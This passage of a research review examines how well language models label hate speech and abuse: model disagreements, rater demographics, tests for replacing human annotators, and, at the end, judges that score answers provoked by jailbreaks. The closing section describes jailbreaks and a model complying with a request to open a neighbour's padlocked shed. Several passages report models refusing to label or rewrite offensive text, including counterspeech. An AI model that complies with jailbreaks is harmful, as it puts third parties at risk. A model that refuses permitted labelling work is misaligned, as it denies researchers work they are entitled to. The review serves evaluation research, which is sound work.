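Sarcasm causes similar problems. One comment in the study is about taking people as they are and not as they should be, followed by an emoji and the word *Leitkultur*, a term associated with the demand that immigrants assimilate. The writer could be mocking either tolerance or assimilation. Classifiers trained on human, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labels all assigned the same label, with confidence of around 0.9, but it differed from the crowd's.

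Models labelling reclaimed slurs often lack information about who is speaking. "So proud of my queer little book club" is affectionate from a member but might not be from a hostile neighbour. Models do respond to clues about the speaker, though not always helpfully. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Speaks Matters* that markers of ethnicity or dialect can flip a hate speech label.

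Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, found large differences in how providers' systems treat slurs. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with hateful, neutral and positive phrases, and ran them through seven systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave hate scores of 0.855 to 0.998 to positive sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" that used slurs for Black people, while OpenAI's moderation service gave them 0.018 to 0.142. The systems also differed on praise for white nationalists, which Mistral's moderation service scored above 0.99 and OpenAI's scored 0.02.

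For openly hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's service. These averages exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Perspective scores toxicity, the moderation services return a confidence, and the general-purpose models gave a rating on request. Fasching and Lelkes also infer different cut-offs for flagging text, about 0.40 for OpenAI's service and about 0.63 for Mistral's. The sentences had no human labels, so the study can't show which system was right.

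The systems in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers deliberately gave them no definition of hate speech. The problem remains even when models share a definition. In the experiment by Reiter and colleagues, where every model had the same definition and gave yes-or-no labels, GPT-5.4 labelled an average of 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8% of the same tweets that way. Across all combinations of model and set-up, the figure ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. The choice of model could therefore halve or double a study's estimate of how common hate speech is.

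### Posts that models decline to label

Some models refuse to process offensive text. Refusals can affect even counterspeech, which opposes abuse but may quote it, as in "Someone told my neighbour to 'go back where you came from' today. Shame on them." Fasching and Lelkes report that Mistral Large often declined to score sentences containing slurs. *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, a 2026 study of hate speech that combines images and text, found that GPT-5 refused a significant number of items. Its standard scoring excludes refused items. A new procedure that asked the model to act as a judge, rather than write about the material, reduced refusals to 77 items, or 6.5%.

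In some experiments, models almost never refused to label content. Only one of 756,000 responses in Reiter and colleagues' experiment was unusable, and GPT-5.2 returned a valid label for every TikTok comment. Refusals seem to be more common when the model has to write something rather than label it. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models asked to rewrite hateful posts in polite language refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The rates were highest on the dataset with the most names of social groups.

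Models refuse to label some kinds of post more often than others, so leaving out the refused posts can distort a study's results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are hateful. A model refuses to label 80 posts, of which 70 are hateful and 10 are counterspeech, and labels all the others correctly. If the researchers drop the refused posts, they find 130 hateful posts among 920, or 14% instead of 20%. They also report perfect recall, although 70 of the 200 hateful posts have no label.

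*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) counted refusals as hate. Doing the same in this example gives 21%, which is closer to the true figure but labels all ten counterspeech posts as hateful. It is safer to report the refusals separately and have people label them.

Missing labels can greatly distort later analysis even when the remaining labels are accurate. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested this on a different task, inferring voters' race from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only about half of the names, and refused or answered "unknown" for most of the others. The labels it gave were 89% correct, but an estimate of the age gap between groups based on them was off by about six years.

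### How good are the human labels?

Human labels are an unreliable standard when only one person labels each comment. In the TikTok study, an expert relabelled 120 comments and agreed with the crud's majority label at a kappa of 0.73, while agreement between pairs of workers averaged 0.47. Taking a majority helped, but the 120 comments came only from the part of the sample that several workers had labelled.

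People's judgements also depend on the context they are given. When Huang, Kwak and An showed workers the 159 disputed tweets alone, the average rating was −0.41 on a scale from −1 (not hateful) to +1 (hateful). When each tweet came with a human-written note explaining its hateful meaning, the average was +0.29. Whether the ratings supported ChatGPT or the original annotators therefore depended on whether workers saw the note.

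A newer problem is that some "human" labels may come from language models. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. From keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up on Prolific, another crowdwork site, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third had done so (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). Asking workers directly not to use a model, and showing the text as an image that they couldn't copy, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%.

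Later estimates vary. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% gave answers consistent with AI help or other outsourcing, despite measures to deter it. That method detects pasted text and implausibly few keystrokes, so it would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer.

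All of these studies concern written answers. Labeling a post "hateful" or "not hateful" takes a few seconds, so workers have less reason to consult a chatbot, and nobody has shown how many do. If some do, a validation study could overstate a model's accuracy. For example, if a model matches unaided workers on 80% of posts and a third of the human labels are copied from that model, measured agreement would rise to about 87%.

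The usual quality checks do little to stop workers from submitting a chatbot's answers. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, which recruited its workers in September 2025, required "Master" status on Mechanical Turk, more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. These rules select workers whose past clients were satisfied, and a worker who relies on a chatbot could easily meet them. Keystroke logs don't help much either when the whole answer is a click. The remaining options include showing posts as images or blocking copying.

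## Whose judgement should a model match when people disagree?

Validation studies usually settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, which treats the minority as mistaken. Some disagreements do come from mistakes. Someone who labels 300 posts in half an hour will get a few wrong, and catching these errors is one reason to hire several raters. But raters also disagree because the instructions don't settle how to label a post, or because they understand the instructions and still judge the post differently.

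A majority vote removes most careless errors, because other raters are unlikely to slip on the same post. But adding raters can't resolve disagreements caused by unclear instructions. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the rater lacks the context to know what the writer meant, from vagueness, where the concept itself is poorly defined. "You people never learn" is ambiguous without the thread above it, because the writer could mean an ethnic group or the owners of a car park that floods every winter. "All landlords are parasites" is vague under a rule against attacking groups, unless the rule specifies whether an occupation counts.

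Other disagreements remain however much context raters have. Two people can read the same thread and the same policy and still differ on whether a joke about nagging wives demeans women. Adding raters gives a more precise estimate of how opinion is divided, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Researchers can rarely tell from the labels alone why raters disagreed, because a six-to-four split looks the same whatever caused it. They can show raters the same item again to catch carelessness, and rewrite the instructions to see whether raters then agree. To find out whether different groups of raters label differently, they need to know who the raters are.

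### What a majority vote discards

Suppose ten people label 100 comments under the bus-lane story as abusive or harmless. Six of the raters are young and four are pensioners.

| Number of comments | Six younger raters | Four pensioners | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| 10 | Abusive | Abusive | Abusive |
| 20 | Harmless | Abusive | Harmless |

The pensioners found 30 comments abusive, but the majority labels mark only ten of them as abusive. In the finished dataset, the other 20, which every pensioner objected to, have the same label as the 70 that nobody minded.

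A model that always agrees with the younger raters matches the majority on all 100 comments, so its accuracy, recall and kappa are perfect. Measured against the pensioners' labels, its recall is 33%. A model that always agrees with the pensioners scores 80% against the majority, so it looks worse. If the researchers had recruited six pensioners and four younger people, the ranking would have reversed. Omar and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated their replacement test. A model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed.

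Recording the share of raters who chose "abusive" would preserve some of the lost information, because the 20 disputed comments would score 0.4 instead of 0. But four raters from different backgrounds could also produce a score of 0.4. To reveal that the objectors were all pensioners, a dataset must keep each rater's label and background.

### How much does a rater's background matter?

DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues released in 2023, has large numbers of people with recorded backgrounds judge the safety of the same chatbot conversations. One part, DICES-350, has more than 100 ratings per conversation, according to *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026). A group that makes up a fifth of the raters therefore supplies about 20 labels for each conversation, enough to estimate its view separately. With five labels per item, as in many datasets, that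 group would supply only one. The raters agree only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.20 in the sample that Omar and colleagues used.

Some of the best-known evidence on raters' identity and beliefs concerns African-American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Raters who were told about a tweet's dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem was missing context. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) reported that more conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

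Demographic groups also rate more ordinary material differently. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that ratings of offensiveness and politeness differ significantly by gender, age and education, with the widest gaps between age groups.

A statistically significant difference between groups can still be a poor predictor of how any one person will label an item. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a single demographic trait explained at most 1.7% of the variation in people's labels for the same item in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN (rated by a roughly representative pool of Americans) and 6.2% in D3CODE, whose raters come from many countries. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

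These percentages make the differences sound smaller than they are. If two equal groups of raters label a post, and 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of the other call it offensive, group membership explains only about 6% of the variation in their labels. That 25-point gap matters a great deal for estimating how each group sees the post, but guesses about individual raters' labels based on their group would still be wrong 37.5% of the time.

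### Whose labels do models reproduce?

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found little sign that models favour particular groups. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three prompts each, and compared the 75,223 resulting labels with those of individual raters. At most, a model was about 5% more likely to agree with one group than with another. The favoured group also changed with the dataset. The models agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters on one of the toxicity datasets. By far the best predictor of whether a model agreed with a rater was how much the raters disagreed about the text.

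Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern. The changing direction of the gap is evidence against a general lean towards white or male raters, but its small average size is weaker evidence. If the younger raters and the pensioners had disagreed on five comments in 100, a model that matched the younger raters every time would have agreed with the pensioners only five percentage points less often than with the younger raters. The study also reduced race to white and non-white, which could hide differences between minority groups.

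In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) compared two models with about 220,000 human labels from five datasets. They calculated the correlation between each model's ratings and the average rating of each demographic group. Most differences between groups appeared in some datasets and vanished or reversed in others, but both models matched Black raters less well than white raters in all five. In the dataset with the smallest gap, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.42 with Black raters and 0.47 with white raters. In one of the datasets with the largest gap, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.67.

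Small numbers may explain some of this gap. Black raters made up less than a tenth of the pool in three of the datasets, and an average based on few people is noisier, which lowers its correlation with the models' ratings. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in one dataset Hispanic raters were also under a tenth of the pool, and the models matched them slightly better than they matched white raters.

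In a study by Alipour and colleagues, race and gender together explained very little of the variation in whether a model gave the same label as a particular person (a pseudo-R² of 0.015). Adding the difficulty of the text, the rater's tendency to find things offensive and the rater's agreement with their own group raised this to 0.213. The researchers treat these added factors as alternatives to demographic bias, but the two can overlap, because a group's experience may make its members more sensitive to certain language.

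Neither study examined political groups, although the findings of Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest that beliefs may matter more than some demographic traits.

### Asking a model to answer as a group member

An easy way to represent a group might be to describe one of its members in the prompt. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) asked five small open-weight models how a person with given traits would rate a text, and compared the answers with ratings from real people with those traits. They tried every combination of the traits recorded in each dataset, from a single trait to the full list.

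On toxicity, four of the five models improved when the prompt described the person using one to three traits. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 with no description to 0.323 with the person's LGBTQ status and political affiliation, the largest gain highlighted in the paper. The full list of eight traits was never best. On politeness, descriptions mostly lowered agreement, and adding race cut Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. On offensiveness, three of the five models did best with no description.

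Even the toxicity gains are probably somewhat inflated. Eight traits allow 255 combinations, so the best one will beat the prompt with no traits partly by luck. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also could not reliably use how strongly each trait influenced people's own ratings to predict which traits would help.

Wang and colleagues ran experiments that help explain such mixed results. They gave nine models a post alone, the post with a rater's profile, or the post and profile with an instruction to reason about how someone with that background might react. They scored the predictions for individual raters and also averaged them to estimate what share of each group, and of all raters, would call the post offensive.

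| | No profile | Profile | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels: balanced accuracy (higher is better) | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Group shares: mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Shares of all raters: mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so guessing gives 0.5. Profiles made almost no difference to predictions for individuals but improved the estimated shares. Wang and colleagues explain this by splitting the expected error into two parts:

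expected squared error = squared error in the model's estimate of the average view + σ²/n

Here σ² is the variance due to raters' individual quirks, and n is the number of raters in the average. With a single rater, this variance hides any small improvement in the model's estimate. Averaging 100 raters reduces its contribution to a hundredth, which makes the improvement detectable.

Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation, which is that profiles make a model's answers vary. A model that receives only the post will tend to give the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, so its estimated share will often be close to 0% or 100%. Different profiles produce a mixture of answers whose average falls in between, which is usually closer to the truth on a disputed post. This can't explain the whole gain, because the models' direct estimates of the general public's view also improved. Even the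 best error in the bottom row, 0.128, corresponds to a typical miss of about 36 percentage points, though it is averaged over models that include some very small ones.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

Researchers can also ask a model directly what share of a group would find a comment toxic. Amin and colleagues did this for women, men and non-binary people, using 120 comments. At least 50 US crowdworkers from the group in question had given their own judgement of each comment. A single model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels, and more accurate than one person's guess about the group. People tended to underestimate how many members would object, and women were especially poor at predicting men's answers.

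Three to five labels are a weak benchmark. If 30% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's labels will typically miss that figure by about 23 percentage points. A model can also do well by predicting what most people find toxic, even if it captures nothing specific to women. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether models could predict the *difference* between two groups' labels for the same comment. For men and non-binary people, human guessers did significantly better than most of the models. They tested one model on DICES, and its error grew as the group became more specific and was generally larger for less common racial groups, so the estimates are least dependable for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

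Amin and colleagues also found that turning on a model's reasoning mode could make its estimates worse, because the model shifted from estimating what people would say to judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. Wang and colleagues generally got better results with reasoning, possibly because they had the model reason about how the rater would likely react.

### When more than one label is defensible

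A single rater may also find two labels reasonable for the same text. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Most validation studies force raters to pick one label anyway, and people and models may choose differently between the reasonable labels.

Suppose people consider 60 of 100 comments clearly harmless, 20 clearly toxic and 20 defensible either way. When they have to choose, they call the 20 borderline comments harmless. Judge A agrees with people about which labels are defensible for each comment, but calls the borderline ones toxic when it has to choose, so it matches 80 of their 100 choices. Judge B treats the borderline comments and ten of the clearly toxic ones as clearly harmless, and matches 90. A platform that selects the judge with the highest agreement would pick judge B. But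 if the platform wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, judge A can identify all 40 such comments and judge B only ten.

Forced choices don't provide enough information to detect this problem. If 70% of raters pick "not toxic", all of them or none of them might also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can't tell which from the choices unless the instructions tell raters how to handle borderline cases, for instance by choosing "maybe". They propose collecting a *response set* instead, in which the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply.

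One study tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The models differed widely in which label they picked when they would have accepted more than one. When rating the fluency of summaries, the chance that a model that had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 10% to 53%. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices, where raters pick a single label, performed as much as 31% worse in use than judges chosen with response sets, where raters mark every label they find acceptable. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second to last by forced choices, though Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets.

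The 31% figure depends on an assumption about how often people would have accepted the other label too. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated human response sets using a range of values for that rate. The experiments show that the wrong judge can be chosen, but not how often this happens in practice. Checking takes fairly little labelling, since about 100 items labelled in both ways were enough to correct most of the problem in their simulations.

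### One shared standard or several?

Omar and colleagues distinguish between projects that need one target per item, usually to train or evaluate a model, and projects that study the disagreement itself. Moderation is the first kind. A platform has to remove a post or leave it up, and two people who post the same sentence can reasonably expect the same treatment. A written standard also gives users a basis for appeal. Replacing it with a separate standard for each group of raters would treat the members of a group as interchangeable, even though a rater's group only weakly predicts that rater's opinion.

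A shared standard need not follow the majority, though. A platform could count a comment as abusive if at least 30% of raters object, or if most raters from the targeted group do. Either rule would raise the number of comments labelled abusive in the bus-lane dataset from ten to 30. Choosing a rule is a policy decision, and a platform that uses a majority vote by default makes that decision in favour of whichever group supplied the most raters.

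Studies of how common abuse is, or whom it affects, lose too much information if they reduce the labels to one standard. For example, reporting that younger raters found 10% of the comments abusive and pensioners found 30% is more informative than giving any single figure. Safety testing needs an overall result, so that a developer can decide whether to release a model, and results by group, to show whether one group considers its answers much less safe. Model estimates could help to find items on which groups are likely to disagree, and people from those groups could then label them. Amin and colleagues add that in some high-stakes decisions the affected people should take part directly, even if a model could predict their average answer more accurately.

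Researchers can put off choosing between these approaches if they keep each annotator's labels, because they can calculate a majority label later but can't recover the individual labels from it. Jigsaw did not document the demographics of the people who labelled Perspective's training data, so, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, researchers could measure bias in Perspective's scores but could not trace its source.

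## When is it justified to replace a human annotator with a model?

Researchers who keep each annotator's labels can also test whether a model would do the job as well as another person. Papers that check model labels at all typically report an agreement figure instead. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for instance, has three open-weight models vote on whether chatbot answers are harmful. In a check of 200 answers per language, the vote matched human labels about 94% of the time. A figure like this isn't enough to justify replacing people without a human score to compare it with.

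Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no accepted threshold for how well a model must agree with human annotators before it can replace them. In one of their tasks, annotators chose which of 16 relations linked two associated words. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority label on only 39% of items, but two people agreed with each other on only 33%, and the model passed the paper's replacement test. On MT-Bench, where experts pick the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items but failed, perhaps partly because each expert had labelled only about 80 items.

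### The Alternative Annotator Test

The test that Calderon and colleagues propose needs at least three people who have labelled many of the same items. Researchers set one of them aside, say Ana, and treat the others' labels as the standard. For each item, they calculate the share of the others who chose Ana's label and the share who chose the model's. They then count how often the model does at least as well as Ana and how often the reverse is true, with ties counting for both.

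Suppose that on 100 comments the two tie on 80, the model is closer to the others on 8 and Ana is closer on 12. The model's rate is 88% and Ana's is 92%. The model doesn't have to beat her, because its labels are much cheaper. It wins if

model's rate > person's rate − ε

where ε is a margin of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. A statistical test (a paired t-test) has to show that the true gap is smaller than the margin. The observed gap here is four points, but with only 100 comments the true gap could plausibly be as large as 11. The model therefore loses to Ana if she is a crowdworker and wins if she is an expert. The researchers repeat the comparison for each person, correct for the number of tests, and accept the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

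Calderon and colleagues allow the largest margin when the annotators are experts, because experts' time is expensive, and recommend a smaller one when annotators agree poorly. It seems odd to be most lenient where the human labels are best. The size of the margin matters a great deal, since almost every model they tried failed with a margin below 0.05 and almost every model passed with one above 0.3. Researchers should therefore fix the margin before they see the results.

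Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Eight of the datasets had at least one model that passed with plain instructions, and nine did when the researchers also tried other prompts, such as ones with four worked examples. None of the datasets concerns hate speech. For the closest one, experts used ten questions to rate replies that people and chatbots wrote to queer teenagers looking for support. Every model passed on whether the reply was sensitive, but no model passed on four of the other questions, a difference that a single verdict for the whole dataset would hide.

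Rare labels cause a more serious problem in research on harmful content. Suppose three people label 200 posts and all agree that ten are hateful. A program that never flags anything does as well as each person on the other 190 posts, so it trails each of them by only five percentage points. With a margin of 0.1, or ten points, it passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and propose weighting the items so that each label counts equally. The gap in this example then becomes 50 points, and the program fails.

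They also note that in hate speech detection a single sensitive annotator, often from an under-represented group, may be the one who recognises the abuse. They suggest giving extra weight to posts that one person flagged, or to the labels of people from the groups concerned. If only one expert is available, researchers can test whether the model or non-experts match the expert better. This would suit a platform whose policy staff have time to label only a few hundred posts.

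Trying many models and prompts makes it more likely that one will pass the test by chance. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated grading of students' answers, tried 5,787 combinations. Only 42% passed, but 90 of the 103 grading criteria had at least one combination that did. With about 56 attempts per criterion, some of these may have passed by chance, so it would be safer to confirm them on new items.

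### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, test whether a model can join a group of annotators without changing how well the group agrees. They replace all of one person's labels with the model's, recalculate the group's Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected agreement score), repeat this for each person, and average the results. The average must be no more than a margin above or below the all-human alpha. The margin is a chosen fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items.

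GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings but failed on judging the truth of politicians' statements. In the second task, alpha was 0.098 for the people and 0.100 with the model, so the failure reflects statistical uncertainty more than any visible difference in agreement. The design makes such results hard to interpret. Even replacing one of the 43 people with random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090. And if the two human groups agreed equally well, the margin would be zero and no model could pass.

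A model also fails the test if it *raises* agreement. This makes sense if the aim is to imitate human variation, but a platform that needs dependable labels would be rejecting a better annotator.

### AltRA-Test

Both tests need the same people to label many of the same items, which rules out much crowdsourced data. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators each rated ten pairs of texts, too few for the Alternative Annotator Test to give a useful winning rate. He and colleagues considered 11 public datasets, including several on hate speech and offensive language, and only two met their requirements.

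AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues introduced in November 2026, doesn't use annotators' identities at all. It needs at least three human labels per item, from anyone, and works as follows:

1. Draw items at random from the labelled set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Copy the three labels and swap one of them, also at random, for the model's label.
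4. Calculate alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, and add a margin of c(1 − human alpha), with c = 0.1.

The researchers repeat this 300 times. The spread of the results (a method called the bootstrap) indicates how much the answer depends on which items happened to be in the sample. The model passes if the fifth percentile of

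mixed alpha − human alpha + 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

is above zero.

For example, a human alpha of 0.60 gives a margin of 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04. A mixed panel with an alpha of 0.57 is 0.03 below the human one, which leaves 0.01 of the margin. But if that remainder varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.018, its fifth percentile is about −0.02 and the model fails. With the same averages, the model would need roughly nine times as many items to pass.

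The margin allows the panel's disagreement to rise by 10%. Only two of the three pairs of labels in a panel of three involve the model, so the model can disagree with people up to 15% more than they disagree with each other, if it uses each label about as often as they do. On a task where half the posts are harmful, a human alpha of 0.60 means that two people disagree on 20% of posts, so the model could disagree with a person on up to 23%.

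Omar and colleagues chose c = 0.1 by simulating annotators whose error rates they knew. With 200 items and four possible labels, models that were more accurate than the human annotators passed 98% of the time, and less accurate models passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate models passed 88% of the time. With only two labels, they passed 82% of the time even with 200 items, so a study that labels posts as harmful or harmless should plan for more than the 100 items that are often enough for other tasks.

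One real dataset allowed a similar check because its images have independently known correct labels, which hate speech lacks. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt, 36 were less accurate than the average person, and none of those passed. Eight of the other nine did.

### How often do models pass?

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each. Not every model can process every kind of input, which left 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which tells the model to reason before answering, 71 pairs passed (35%). With each model's best prompt, 95 passed (47%), though choosing the best of up to five prompts on the same items probably inflates that figure a little. In 49 of the 71 pairs that passed with the default prompt, adding the model raised the panel's agreement.

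Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the choice of model or prompt. Every model passed on star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed on rating how persuasive an argument is. Three of the datasets concern abuse or safety, and 11 models labelled each of them.

| Dataset | What annotators rate | Human alpha | Margin | Highest mixed alpha | Models that pass with their best prompt |
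|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring-Hate-Speech | Severity of hate speech, three levels | 0.53 | 0.047 | 0.51 | 0 |
| ConvAbuse | Severity of abuse in conversations with AI systems, five levels | 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.75 | 3 |
| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot conversations, three levels | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.22 | 4 |

No model passed the test on hate speech, but two came close. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash had mixed alphas between 0.49 and 0.51 with every prompt, which is inside the margin on average. They failed because the lower bound was outside it, and a larger sample might have changed the verdict. The six open-weight models did much worse, with mixed alphas of 0.27 to 0.45 on the default prompt. Labels unrelated to the posts would give about 0.18, because one of the three pairs in each panel would still be two humans. A failed test can therefore mean that a model is clearly worse than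 people or only that the sample was too small, so researchers should publish the mixed alpha along with the verdict.

Whether a model qualifies also depends on the test. AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test gave the same verdict in 68 of the 94 cases where both could be run. On DICES, the Alternative Annotator Test accepted nine of the 11 models, AltRA-Test four and the Statistical Turing Test two. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, beat 81% of the individual annotators even though adding it to the panel at least halved alpha. This may be because the Alternative Annotator Test counts raw matches, while alpha corrects for chance. DICES has no answer key to show which test was right.

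### Passing overall and passing in every group

An overall pass can hide poor agreement with a smaller group, because AltRA-Test draws its panels from everyone. Since DICES records its annotators' backgrounds, Omar and colleagues could run the test again within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Of the four models that passed overall, only Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open-weight model, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups, including that one. (The Statistical Turing Test rejected Gemma, because it raised agreement.)

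This result justifies a closer look at how Latinx annotators' judgements differ from these models' labels, but it is weak evidence of a bias against them. All the failures were narrow. A model with a 95% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only about half the time if the tests were independent. The three models were also tested against the same 22 Latinx annotators, so an unusual set of annotators could have affected all three results. In eight of the 13 groups, human alpha was below 0.2, the minimum Omar and colleagues recommend for using the test, so passes in those groups mean little too.

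### What a pass doesn't cover

The minimum of 0.2 exists because the margin grows as people agree less. In the simulations, a model that labelled items at random never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05. If the human labels are close to noise, a random model is as good as another person, and it is sensible to rewrite the instructions or find better annotators. The Alternative Annotator Test has a similar weakness, and Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could exploit it by recruiting poor annotators. They ask researchers to report human agreement alongside every result.

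None of these tests can detect errors that people and models share. If annotators tend to mistake African-American English for abuse, as some of the raters described earlier did, a model with the same tendency will agree with them more than one without it, and so look better. When Omar and colleagues gave only the simulated people a shared bias, the pass rate of the more accurate models fell to 91%. A less accurate model that shared the people's bias still passed only 2% of the time, so shared errors don't make the test useless. But the test measures agreement with the available annotators, and adding more with the same bias won't help.

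A pass also applies only to the kind of text in the sample, and to the model and prompt that produced the labels. A rare topic in the sample has little influence on the result, so GPT-5.2 could pass a test on the TikTok comments despite its errors on border control. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that passing the Alternative Annotator Test doesn't guarantee sound statistical conclusions from a model's labels. A platform still needs to check precision and recall.

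Finally, the tests compare a model with a single annotator, while many projects use the majority label of three or more. If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time is a fair substitute for any one of them, but replacing all three with it would double the error rate. Running the same model three times would help little, because it repeats its errors. A team that plans to drop its human annotators should therefore compare the model with the majority label it would replace, scoring both against labels from a separate set of annotators.

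## How accurate are models at judging harmful answers from other models?

People wrote most of the texts in the labelling studies described so far, but safety tests concern answers from other models. Testers often provoke these answers with *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give.

### Refusal, empty compliance and usable harm

Suppose three models receive the earlier request about getting into a neighbour's padlocked shed. The first declines. The second begins "Certainly, here is a step-by-step plan" and then recommends staying calm and planning ahead. The third names a tool and explains how to use it on the lock. The second answer is the hardest to classify, because it isn't a refusal but wouldn't help anyone open a padlock.

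The simplest judge is a program that counts every answer as harmful unless it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". It would flag the advice about staying calm. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) would not, because it counts an answer as harmful only if it shows an understanding of the request and answers it completely. Definitions also differ on instructions that wouldn't work. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) told their raters to consider whether an answer would materially help someone do harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) were interested in whether the model was willing to comply, so a confident but useless method for opening the lock could still count as harmful.

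*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 jailbreak studies and found that their evaluation systems lacked criteria specific to each request. A general rule about completeness doesn't specify what a complete answer to a particular request would contain. Different kinds of harm also require different criteria. For example, *SceneJailEval* points out that an answer's truth is irrelevant if the harm is hate speech.

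### The HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT

Many safety papers rely on one of two judges from 2024. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard set of harmful requests and used it to compare 18 ways of provoking harmful answers from 33 models. It also released a judge, a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B with extra training, that outputs "yes" or "no" depending on whether an answer carries out the request. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes this judge's agreement with people as comparable to GPT-4's.

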